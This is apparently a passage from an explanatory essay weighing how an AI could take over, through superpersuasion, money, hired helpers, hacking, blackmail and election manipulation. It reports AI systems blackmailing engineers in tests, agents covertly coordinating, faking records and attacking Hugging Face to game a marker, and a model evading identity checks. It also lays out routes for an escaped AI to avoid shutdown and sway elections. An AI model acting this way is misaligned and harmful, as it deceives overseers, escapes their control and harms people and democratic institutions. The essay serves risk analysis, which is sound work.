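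In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before any of the experiments above, Mercier said he wasn't worried about persuasive AI, though he admitted to knowing little about the technology. He thought the main limit was people's attention. Even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, "five people are going to read the book", and those five would probably have strong opinions already. He said that people do respond to good arguments, especially in conversation with someone they have no reason to distrust, but he couldn't see how anyone could have such conversations with millions of people at once. A chatbot is an obvious way to do it, provided people want to talk to it.

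The new experiments support Mercier on attention more than on vigilance. Participants in the 2026 contest could hardly tell honest persuaders from dishonest ones. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* had anticipated this weakness when the book came out. It accepted that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubted that deception therefore rarely works. Mercier could fairly reply that people rely mainly on knowing whose reputation will suffer if a claim turns out to be false, and that a 14-minute chat with an anonymous stranger doesn't let them know this.

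Another doubt is whether AI models can get enough practice at persuasion. They learn about people mainly by reading, and they get little chance to try to influence someone and see what happens. Hiring enough humans for an AI to practise on would be expensive, and an AI that practises on other AIs may learn the wrong lessons. This objection is weaker since the 2025 experiments, in which training on about 56,000 recorded conversations made a small model 50% more persuasive. AI companies hold vastly more conversations than that, and some of them must end with users saying they have changed their minds. The UK AI Security Institute is withholding most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because they could help someone train a more persuasive model.

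A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong post arguing the opposite, suggested that evolution has already pushed human persuasion close to its limit. Our ancestors' success depended on influencing each other and hardly at all on mathematics, so an AI should overtake us in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. That seems a good reason to expect slower progress in persuasion, but the AI won the 2026 contest by writing 294 words in under a second, an ability humans never had a chance to evolve.

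### Better than any human, or able to persuade anyone of anything?

People who argue about superpersuasion often have very different abilities in mind. From the weakest to the strongest, an AI might be:

1. A good salesperson, about as convincing as a capable car dealer or a friend who badly wants something.
2. A charismatic leader, who can get some people to drop their old goals and devote themselves to a cause.
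3. A personal charismatic leader for millions of people at once, with a different appeal for each.
4. A hypnotist of the kind found in fiction, who makes people do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands.
5. A remote control, which can make anyone do anything with the right text or sound.

Existing models are more persuasive than a good salesperson on questions of policy. No experiment has shown one acting as a charismatic leader, and Mercier agreed with his interviewer that the limit of persuasion is probably not far above what the most charismatic humans can do. Mowshowitz rules out mind control, so his plan can't rely on an AI that hypnotizes people or controls them as if by remote control.

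An AI could be more persuasive than any human and still be far from able to persuade anyone of anything. In the 2026 contest, the AI beat every human group, but only 48% of the participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. These were ordinary questions of public policy, and the participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, so these experiments give little idea of how well an AI could persuade an army officer to obey an illegal order.

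Some writers also count bribery, blackmail and drugs as superpersuasion. This broader definition makes superpersuasion far more plausible, but most of the effect would then come from the money or the secret.

### Could an AI get further than the experiments suggest?

Experiments give little support to a reasonable argument that believers in superpersuasion often make. Even the best preacher, politician or con artist persuades only a minority of people, but most people would fall for someone. An AI that had the skills of all these persuaders, and knew which to use on whom, should therefore succeed far more often than any one of them. But in 71% of the human conversations in the first two experiments of the 2026 contest, the persuader said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. Some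 of the most frightening persuaders also used more than words. As another reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* pointed out, the cult leader Charles Manson held on to his followers with drugs and power games.

A long relationship may persuade people more than eloquence does. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, imagines a politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. A think-tank study and the mood among constituents seem to confirm this, but both can be traced to the same AI. The politician has no particular reason to treat this warning differently from the earlier ones.

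One commenter objected that human experts also mislead the politicians they advise, and democracies have survived it. The same commenter thought the post was really about deference, since the politician gives in because the AI is usually right, however well or badly it argues. Whether we call this persuasion or deference makes little difference for a takeover, but we can't learn much from persuasion experiments about a politician who gives in because of the AI's track record. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues used their chatbot for about three months. Those who trusted it more at the start changed their views slightly more, but the difference could be chance. Nobody has tested an adviser that had been right about important matters for years.

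An AI could also look for people who are easy to persuade. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, studied 770 people who talked to one of four leading models about subjects such as climate change. According to *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes the same data, the researchers chose the sample to represent Italian adults and followed them through four rounds. They found that only susceptible people were open to persuasion, and that trust in AI and emotional appeals moved them. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2026 contest, in which the AI outdid the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 kinds of participant examined. Even if the finding is right, it is only partly reassuring. If, for example, one person in 10,000 would do almost anything a chatbot asked, an AI that talked to 100 million people could find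 10,000 of them.

Most of those people would be of little use, because few of them would command troops or run a company. *Slightly super persuasion will do* proposes that an AI could back many ambitious people and drop the ones who got nowhere. It also argues that the heads of AI companies would be unusually good targets, since they expect AI to turn out well and are attached to what they have built. That may be true, but there are only a few such people, and an AI that needed one in particular could not make up for failure by trying many others. A friend of the post's author objected that people, unlike software with an unrepaired flaw, notice when someone is exploiting them and push back.

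### What do chatbot-linked delusions show?

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Writers call this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. *Slightly super persuasion will do* relies on accounts of people who came to believe that they were historically important or intellectually special, or who treated the chatbot as a lover or a god. Some of them wrecked their lives as a result. The post calls this clear evidence that AI can already "hack" human beings.

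If chatbots cause such changes, the experiments missed an important effect, because ruining your life is a much bigger change than a 13-point shift on a policy question. A drastic effect on a handful of people would barely change an average taken over thousands. The experimental conversations were also short, while the delusions seem to grow over long ones.

However, the post doesn't establish the cause. It names no cases, gives no medical histories and doesn't compare chatbot users with anyone else. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them would have become psychotic anyway. A chatbot that agrees with everything may also reinforce a delusion the user already had, which is dangerous but different from choosing a belief and persuading the user of it. According to the post, the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average. Its prediction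 that smarter models will affect healthier people as well is a guess.

An AI that wanted power would need people to believe particular things and then do particular jobs well, and deluded people would be unreliable. Ordinary affection might be more useful, and some users have already campaigned to keep a chatbot they were fond of. A commenter on the post imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that a few talented people had become attached to. They might never have worked together otherwise, but they could trust one another because each of them trusted the AI.

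## How could a program without a body get money, helpers and leverage?

Even a very persuasive AI would need someone to sign leases and carry boxes. A common objection to takeover stories is that software on the internet can't do these things itself, so people could ignore it or unplug it. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* answers with a comparison to lions. Humanity can do what it likes with lions, but a pack of lions would tear apart a lone human who had no tools and nothing to make them from. Alexander thinks a lone superintelligence would be better off than that human, because it would start out surrounded by people and their technology, and could use both.

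In principle he is right. Plenty of people run businesses on other continents by email and never touch the goods. But those people have bank accounts, legal identities and staff who know who is paying them, and an escaped AI would have none of these. It would have to earn or steal money, hire people who didn't know who they were working for, trick employees into giving it access, or threaten to reveal people's secrets. Humans have done all of this from a distance, and AI models have done some of it too.

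### Money

Satoshi Nakamoto's Bitcoin fortune is a weaker precedent than Alexander suggested, because the coins that researchers attribute to Nakamoto have sat almost untouched for more than fifteen years. Nakamoto got rich anonymously, but never showed that an anonymous person could use that much money to get buildings, staff and political allies.

Moving stolen money can be harder than taking it. In 2016, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of almost a billion dollars from its account in New York. Bank staff stopped most of the transfers, including one in which they noticed a spelling mistake. About $81 million reached the Philippines, where accomplices laundered much of it through casinos.

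AI now does much of the labour in some online crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In several, people with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to steal customer data, and demanded payment not to publish it. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers, which took about 34 hours. One attacker also claimed to have collected "bug bounties", which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies under attack. An AI could earn bug bounties legally, though it would need an account to receive them.

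In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Models have improved enormously since then, so this is a poor guide to what one could earn today. According to Anthropic, a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

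### Hired hands

During the 2016 US election campaign, Russians in St Petersburg posed online as American activists. They paid one American to build a cage on the back of a truck and another to dress up as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. As far as US prosecutors could tell, neither knew that their employers were Russian.

In 2023, an AI got a person to help it with a very small task. With some help from researchers who were testing it, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

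These were small jobs that seemed harmless on their own. Someone setting up a secret data centre would need electricians, an accountant and a landlord, and some of them would turn up late, do bad work or ask what the place was for. Splitting the work into small pieces hides its purpose, but it also leaves nobody on site able to tell when a piece is wrong. A human boss could visit, while an AI would have to rely on photos and phone calls. With enough copies of itself, though, it could supervise every worker full-time.

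Some people might help the AI knowingly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity, and might release a self-preserving AI on purpose. Others might take the risk for profit. Such people could open bank accounts for the AI and lie to inspectors, but they would also know enough to expose it if they changed their minds.

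### Tricking people, and tricking other AIs

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or help. In early 2024, human criminals tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying out about $25 million, using a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

An AI did most of the work in the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a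 summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. An escaped AI might also recruit other AIs by deceiving them, without having to pay them.

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding criminals and lone activists who worked the same way. One group with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in government and defence. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrote the malware whenever the products detected it. The humans intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

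The models in these campaigns were weaker than Anthropic's best, so an AI can probably do more in a break-in than the campaigns showed. But people still chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen, and an AI acting for itself would have to work out whose secrets were worth having.

### Would an AI use blackmail?

Secrets can give power over people who would never take a bribe. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, and presidents reportedly hesitated to dismiss him because of his files. Blackmail can also fail. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a tape from its bugs in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. King guessed who had sent it and continued his civil rights work.

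AI models have tried blackmail in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of the original set-up, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

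In June 2025 Anthropic published results of blackmail tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, resorting to blackmail in 96% of runs (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Critics object that the story was contrived. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few options, and a model that reads about an affair and an imminent shutdown may simply continue the plot in the obvious way. The rates therefore don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. There is some evidence that the models weren't just playing along. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. But a model's statements about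 its beliefs can mislead, and Anthropic later admitted that in 2026 it had relied too heavily on Claude's.

More recent models seem to seek power only rarely when nothing pushes them towards it. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models a total of 2,800 tasks looking after a simulated computer system. In some runs, they threatened to shut the model down if it failed too many tasks. They estimated that the models showed signs of power-seeking, such as hoarding resources, creating secret ways back in or resisting shutdown, at a rate between 0% and about 5%, depending on the model. Cheating on the tests and resisting changes of goal were more common. None of the tasks offered the model a compromising secret, so the study doesn't show whether newer models would still turn to blackmail.

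The blackmail experiments also tested only whether a model would make the threat. The engineer was fictional, and a real one might have confessed to his wife or called the company's lawyers instead of giving in.

### What were the AIs trying to do in the 2026 break-ins?

In the summer of 2026, models from several companies attacked real outside systems during security tests. The largest attack came from OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 records of what those agents had done for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both organizations study the risks of advanced AI.

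OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

The agents were trying to cheat on an exercise. They had already worked out how to generate the right answers, but they assumed that an automatic marker would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't solved the exercise properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked. OpenAI wasn't using that kind of marker, so the agents could have got full marks just by handing in the answers.

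The agents also meant most of their concealment for this imaginary marker. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about fooling humans. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of them carried on. None tried to warn a human. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

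The agents once had a chance to manipulate a person. One agent had found a way to send emails and considered asking a researcher for access to private data. It first asked the other agents for permission, and dropped the idea when one of them refused because this would be social engineering. The attack on Hugging Face still continued, so the agents' scruples were inconsistent at best.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records for similar cases and found four, all involving Claude models that had internet access by mistake. In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, then used login details leaked by a machine that had installed it to get into a security company's database. In its first account of the cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real targets for part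 of the exercise. After a closer look, it blamed recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide anything or had any goal beyond the exercise.

In a simulated version of the worst case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

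In 10 of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had switched off some safeguards, had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what was off limits there. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

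The testers had asked these models to hack something. Where investigators looked into motives, they found models trying to finish or cheat on an exercise, and no sign that any of them wanted to rule. Still, hundreds of agents stole access and worked together for days to pursue a trivial goal. An AI with a larger goal would have more reason to do the same.

### From a break-in to a lasting organisation

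To take over, an AI would need money, helpers and computers it could still use a year later. Identity checks are one obstacle, and Claude Mythos 5 spent more than 1,000 of its 1,881 recorded actions getting past them to publish a package on a software site. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency and for login details to payment services so that it could buy a number, but failed. It eventually found a free email provider that the site had not blocked. The site removed the package within an hour.

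A bank usually asks for much more than an email provider does, including an identity document and a face to match it. The standard way around such checks is to use a real person's identity or help. North Korean programmers, whom sanctions bar from American jobs, work remotely for American companies under stolen identities, while helpers in the United States keep the company laptops running in their homes. One woman in Arizona helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme earned millions of dollars, but it depended on people the police could find, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

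The OpenAI agents came closest to building an organisation of their own. Some assigned work to other agents, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with more time left. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, but a new set of agents built another two days later.

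Then, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the network probably shut them down. Activity collapsed, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some noticed they had lost access and waited for it to come back. A company can survive losing its managers because it owns property and has staff who want to be paid, but the agents had no property and all ran on OpenAI's computers.

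METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had reached a similar judgement before the attack. It concluded that the agents working inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make such groups very hard to remove, but METR expected this to change as AI improved.

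Computers would be the hardest thing for the AI to replace, because the owner of rented or stolen machines could switch them off. Theft can work for a while. In the extortion cases that Anthropic investigated, an attacker used one victim's stolen access to an AI service for about three weeks. North Korea's hackers and programmers also lose accounts and start again, but they work from a country where no American company can cut the power. An AI would have no such refuge until it controlled a data centre or found a powerful protector.

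A superintelligence would presumably be much better than today's models at forging documents, choosing helpers and covering its bills. Its intelligence would be less useful against an owner who can shut it down, unless the owner doesn't know anything is wrong. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An AI would be even safer from shutdown if its owner wanted to keep it running, like the CEO in Kastner's story.

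## Could an AI decide who governs by manipulating elections?

A head of government could protect an AI even better than the owner of a data centre could, because governments command the police and the army and regulate AI companies. To put a friendly candidate in office, an AI could falsify the count, influence who votes and what they see, or change voters' minds. Many countries protect the count well. Chatbots have changed some people's voting plans in experiments, but ordinary campaigning has so little effect in general elections that an AI would probably struggle to swing one that wasn't already close. Even if its candidate won, courts and legislatures would limit what the candidate could do.

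### Falsifying the count

Hacking a voting machine might be easy for a superintelligence, but the false result would also have to match the paper ballots. Nearly all American voters now fill in a paper ballot or use a machine that prints one. Roughly 10,000 local authorities run the elections, with different equipment and staff. After the 2020 presidential election, officials in Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state by about 12,000 votes.

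A much smaller check is often enough. Suppose 10 million people vote, and the machines report that one of two candidates won by 100,000 votes. If the other candidate really won, the machines must have recorded at least 50,000 votes for the wrong person, or 0.5% of the total. Officials who pick 600 paper ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it would then have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record, which would justify a wider check. Even a very clever AI couldn't improve its chance of escaping detection unless it could tamper with the paper or predict which ballots the officials will pick.

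Audits work only if the paper records are correct. Some machines print the voter's choices, and if voters don't read the printout, hacked software could print the wrong name and an audit would confirm the false result. Some countries vote without paper or rarely check the paper records.

Proof of fraud doesn't remove anyone from office by itself. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. Opposition volunteers had collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these showed their candidate ahead by about two to one. Maduro still began another term because he had the courts and the army on his side. He and his predecessor had spent years gaining control of both, so falsifying a count seems to work better for keeping power than for gaining it.

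### Who votes, and what they see

Keeping an opponent's supporter at home changes the margin by one vote, while converting that person changes it by two, but staying at home is a smaller step than changing sides. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls that used an AI copy of Biden's voice to urge them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. Biden won the primary easily.

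Facebook ads may have lowered turnout in the 2016 US presidential election. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used an app to record the Facebook ads that about 13,500 Americans saw in the six weeks before the election, then looked up who had voted. They focused on ads from undisclosed sponsors, including Russians, that called for an election boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted minor candidates or attacked a candidate from the viewer's own side. Turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among people who saw such ads than among similar people who didn't. Among non-white voters in the places the ads targeted most heavily, the gap was about 17 points.

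The study is decent evidence that suppression ads can reduce turnout slightly, but weak evidence that they can reduce it dramatically. Kim and colleagues equate the average effect with 4.7 million lost votes, but that is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the whole adult population, many of whom never saw the ads. Nobody assigned the ads at random, and people who saw them did not differ significantly in turnout from people who had seen no political ads, or from people who had seen only other political ads. A 17-point effect from a few Facebook ads is also hard to believe when other advertising does so little.

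The owner of a large platform has an easier way to change turnout. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a banner that Facebook showed American users on election day in 2012. It had a reminder to vote, a link for finding their polling place and the names of up to four friends who had already voted. A similar banner in 2010 brought an estimated 340,000 extra people to the polls out of about 60 million users, or one for every 180. Facebook showed the banner to nearly everyone, but an AI that ran the site could show it mainly to people likely to support its candidate, and each user would see only a harmless reminder.

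Propaganda from outside the platform has worked less well. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. It estimated that Russian accounts could have reached 32 million Americans, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of the audience was already likely to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user saw about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

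Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changing one's views or vote. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. An effect at the top of that range could still decide a very close state. The study also covered only Twitter posts. Russian hackers had stolen and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and those emails reached voters through ordinary news coverage, which had a far larger audience than the Russian accounts. An AI that is good at breaking into computers might influence an election more by leaking real secrets than by writing propaganda.

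### The Romanian election

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had become popular on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result. Then the government published intelligence reports describing about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts that had promoted Georgescu, and the court annulled the election two days before the final round.

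The court blamed undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI, but gave few details about what AI had done. Neither the court nor the intelligence services showed how many votes the accounts had swayed. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberals, who had their own candidate, had paid for a campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. Georgescu also appealed to many people who were angry with the established parties.

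Even so, online manipulation has its best chance in elections like Romania's. The first round had more than a dozen candidates and many undecided voters, and fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so shifting a few thousand votes could have changed who reached the final round. A court was the safeguard that worked in the end. It annulled the election without needing to prove that the manipulation had succeeded. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in 2025, and a centrist won it.

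If suspicion of foreign interference is enough to cancel an election, an AI could fake evidence that a foreign state was helping a candidate the AI wanted to stop. Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that Russia's campaign may have had more effect through the American reaction to it than through the posts themselves.

Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. Nobody yet knows how many votes such conversations changed in the American midterm elections of November 2026. To find out, researchers would need to know who had talked to an AI and how they would otherwise have voted. This kind of work is slow, and Kim and colleagues published their analysis of the 2016 ads more than nine years after that election.

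### Do chatbots win votes?

The best evidence that AI can change voters' minds comes from experiments, published in December 2025, that David Rand and his colleagues ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates in a short text conversation, which lasted about six minutes in the American experiment. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

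| Election | Participants | Shift among the candidate's opponents | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | about 1 in 25 |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points | about 1 in 10 |

The shifts come from Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), and the last column comes from Rand's comments in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports the American figures differently, with the larger shift among Harris voters. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

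The chatbots did better where people had weaker opinions. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. In the same article, Rand called the American effect "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point.

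Field experiments on real campaigns give even less reason to expect large effects. Kalla and Broockman analysed 40 earlier experiments on campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls, canvassing and television advertisements, and ran nine more with a door-to-door canvassing organisation (*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, 2017). Their best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero. For the earlier experiments, their best estimate was that contact within two months of the election persuaded about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

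Timing explains some of the difference between these results and Rand's. Kalla and Broockman found that contacting voters long before an election often seems to persuade them when the effect is measured immediately, but that this effect fades before election day. The same methods usually don't work close to the vote. Rand's team ran the American experiment about two months before the election and measured the main effect immediately, so some of that effect may fade too. Rand also warned that voting intentions are not actual votes.

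Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels decide most people's votes, and that voters have already heard every argument they care to remember by election day. If so, a more persuasive campaigner might not do much better. The canvassers in their experiments had voters' full attention on the doorstep and still barely changed their choices.

An AI might be more persuasive than a canvasser with a script, because it can answer almost any objection with a fact the voter hasn't heard. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from opinions to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues mention petitions and donations as examples, but people can sign a petition and still support the same party.

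An AI could exploit the exceptions that Kalla and Broockman found. Contact changed votes by about three points on ballot measures, and it also seemed to work in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. An AI that wanted a friendly legislature could therefore concentrate on influencing which candidates win primaries. Fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so each converted voter counts for more.

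Careful targeting was another exception. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reported in a summary for campaigners that one organisation had run early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The method is expensive for humans and works only in some elections. An AI already talking to millions of people could run such experiments continually, which seems a more realistic advantage than an ability to persuade anyone.

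### How many conversations would it take?

In a two-candidate election with 20 million voters, an AI whose candidate was going to lose by 100,000 votes could reverse the result by getting 50,001 of the opponent's supporters to switch, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds it to the other. The table shows roughly how many of the opponent's supporters the AI would have to reach to switch that many.

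| Assumed effect | Voters who switch | People to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation, as in Canada or Poland, just before the vote | 1 in 10 | 500,000 |
| Chatbot conversation, as in the US, just before the vote | 1 in 25 | 1.25 million |
| The same US conversation a month earlier | 1 in 75 | 3.75 million |
| Ordinary campaign contact, most optimistic estimate | 1 in 175 | 8.75 million |
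| Ordinary campaign contact, best guess | 1 in 800 | 40 million |

The third row assumes that changes in voting intentions fade as fast as changes in opinions, to a third of their original size. The other rows assume that people vote as they said they would.

In this example, the opponent has about 10 million supporters. Based on the American figures, one in eight of them would have to have a political conversation with a chatbot just before the vote, or more than a third of them a month earlier. If the effect were as small as Kalla and Broockman's best guess, the AI would need to reach four times as many supporters as the opponent has.

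Getting people to talk is the main difficulty. If the AI invited all 10 million and one in 20 accepted, it would have 500,000 conversations and win 20,000 votes, but fewer than 7,000 of those would remain after a month. Money would hardly matter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Winning 50,001 votes with AI would therefore cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million, a small sum for a national campaign. The same paper concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to get enough people to use persuasive ones.

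The opposing campaign may have an equally good AI. If that campaign holds a million conversations and the AI's own campaign holds 1.25 million, the net gain is only 10,000 votes. To win, the AI would need 1.25 million more conversations than its opponent. Olejnik, in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, expects that all campaigns will soon use AI and that the result will depend on how they use it. If both campaigns relied on copies of the same AI, it could get around this by doing worse work for one of them.

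Some elections are much closer than this one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 269 of his voters had switched, Al Gore would have won. Based on the American chatbot figures, persuading them would have taken fewer than 7,000 conversations. But nobody knew beforehand that so few votes in Florida would decide the presidency. An AI would have to spread its effort over every state that might be close, or support friendly candidates in hundreds of smaller elections and expect many of them to lose.

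### Could subtle influence add up?

In Kastner's story, Agent-5 already runs the world's social media, so it could manipulate people without having to draw them into a conversation. One critic guessed that subtle manipulation by such an AI could raise the CEO's odds of becoming dictator by a factor of ten at most. Kastner replied that Agent-5 could nudge people all over the internet at once and tailor each nudge to what it had learned about that person's emotional triggers. He thinks social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, so a superintelligence deliberately trying to shape them could do far more.

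So far, the evidence on personalised messages gives this reply little support. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to individual users with their personal data. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more persuasive than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* cites successful uses of targeting in several settings, and argues that its main limits have been the work of profiling people and the lack of dialogue, both of which AI could overcome.

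Subtle manipulation may also have little effect. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, opinions hardly moved. Another reader of Kastner's post objected that the story doesn't explain how an AI would go from nudging large groups of people to getting a particular person to do a particular thing. A feed might make a million people like the CEO slightly more, but getting one general or judge to cooperate would take something quite different.

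However, the critic's factor of ten is only partly reassuring. Multiplying the odds by ten barely helps an outsider, but it raises a 10% chance to 53%, because odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9. An AI that could choose its front man would presumably look for a serious contender.

Such a person might not need to win an election. Gerald Ford became US president in 1974 without having won a national election. Richard Nixon had nominated him to replace a vice-president who resigned over a corruption scandal, and then Nixon resigned too. One variant of the OpenBrain story follows this route, with a scandal that Agent-5 discovers or invents. Both houses of Congress would have to confirm the new vice-president, so the AI would have to influence a few hundred politicians instead of millions of voters, and it could learn a great deal about each politician.

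### What does winning an election buy?

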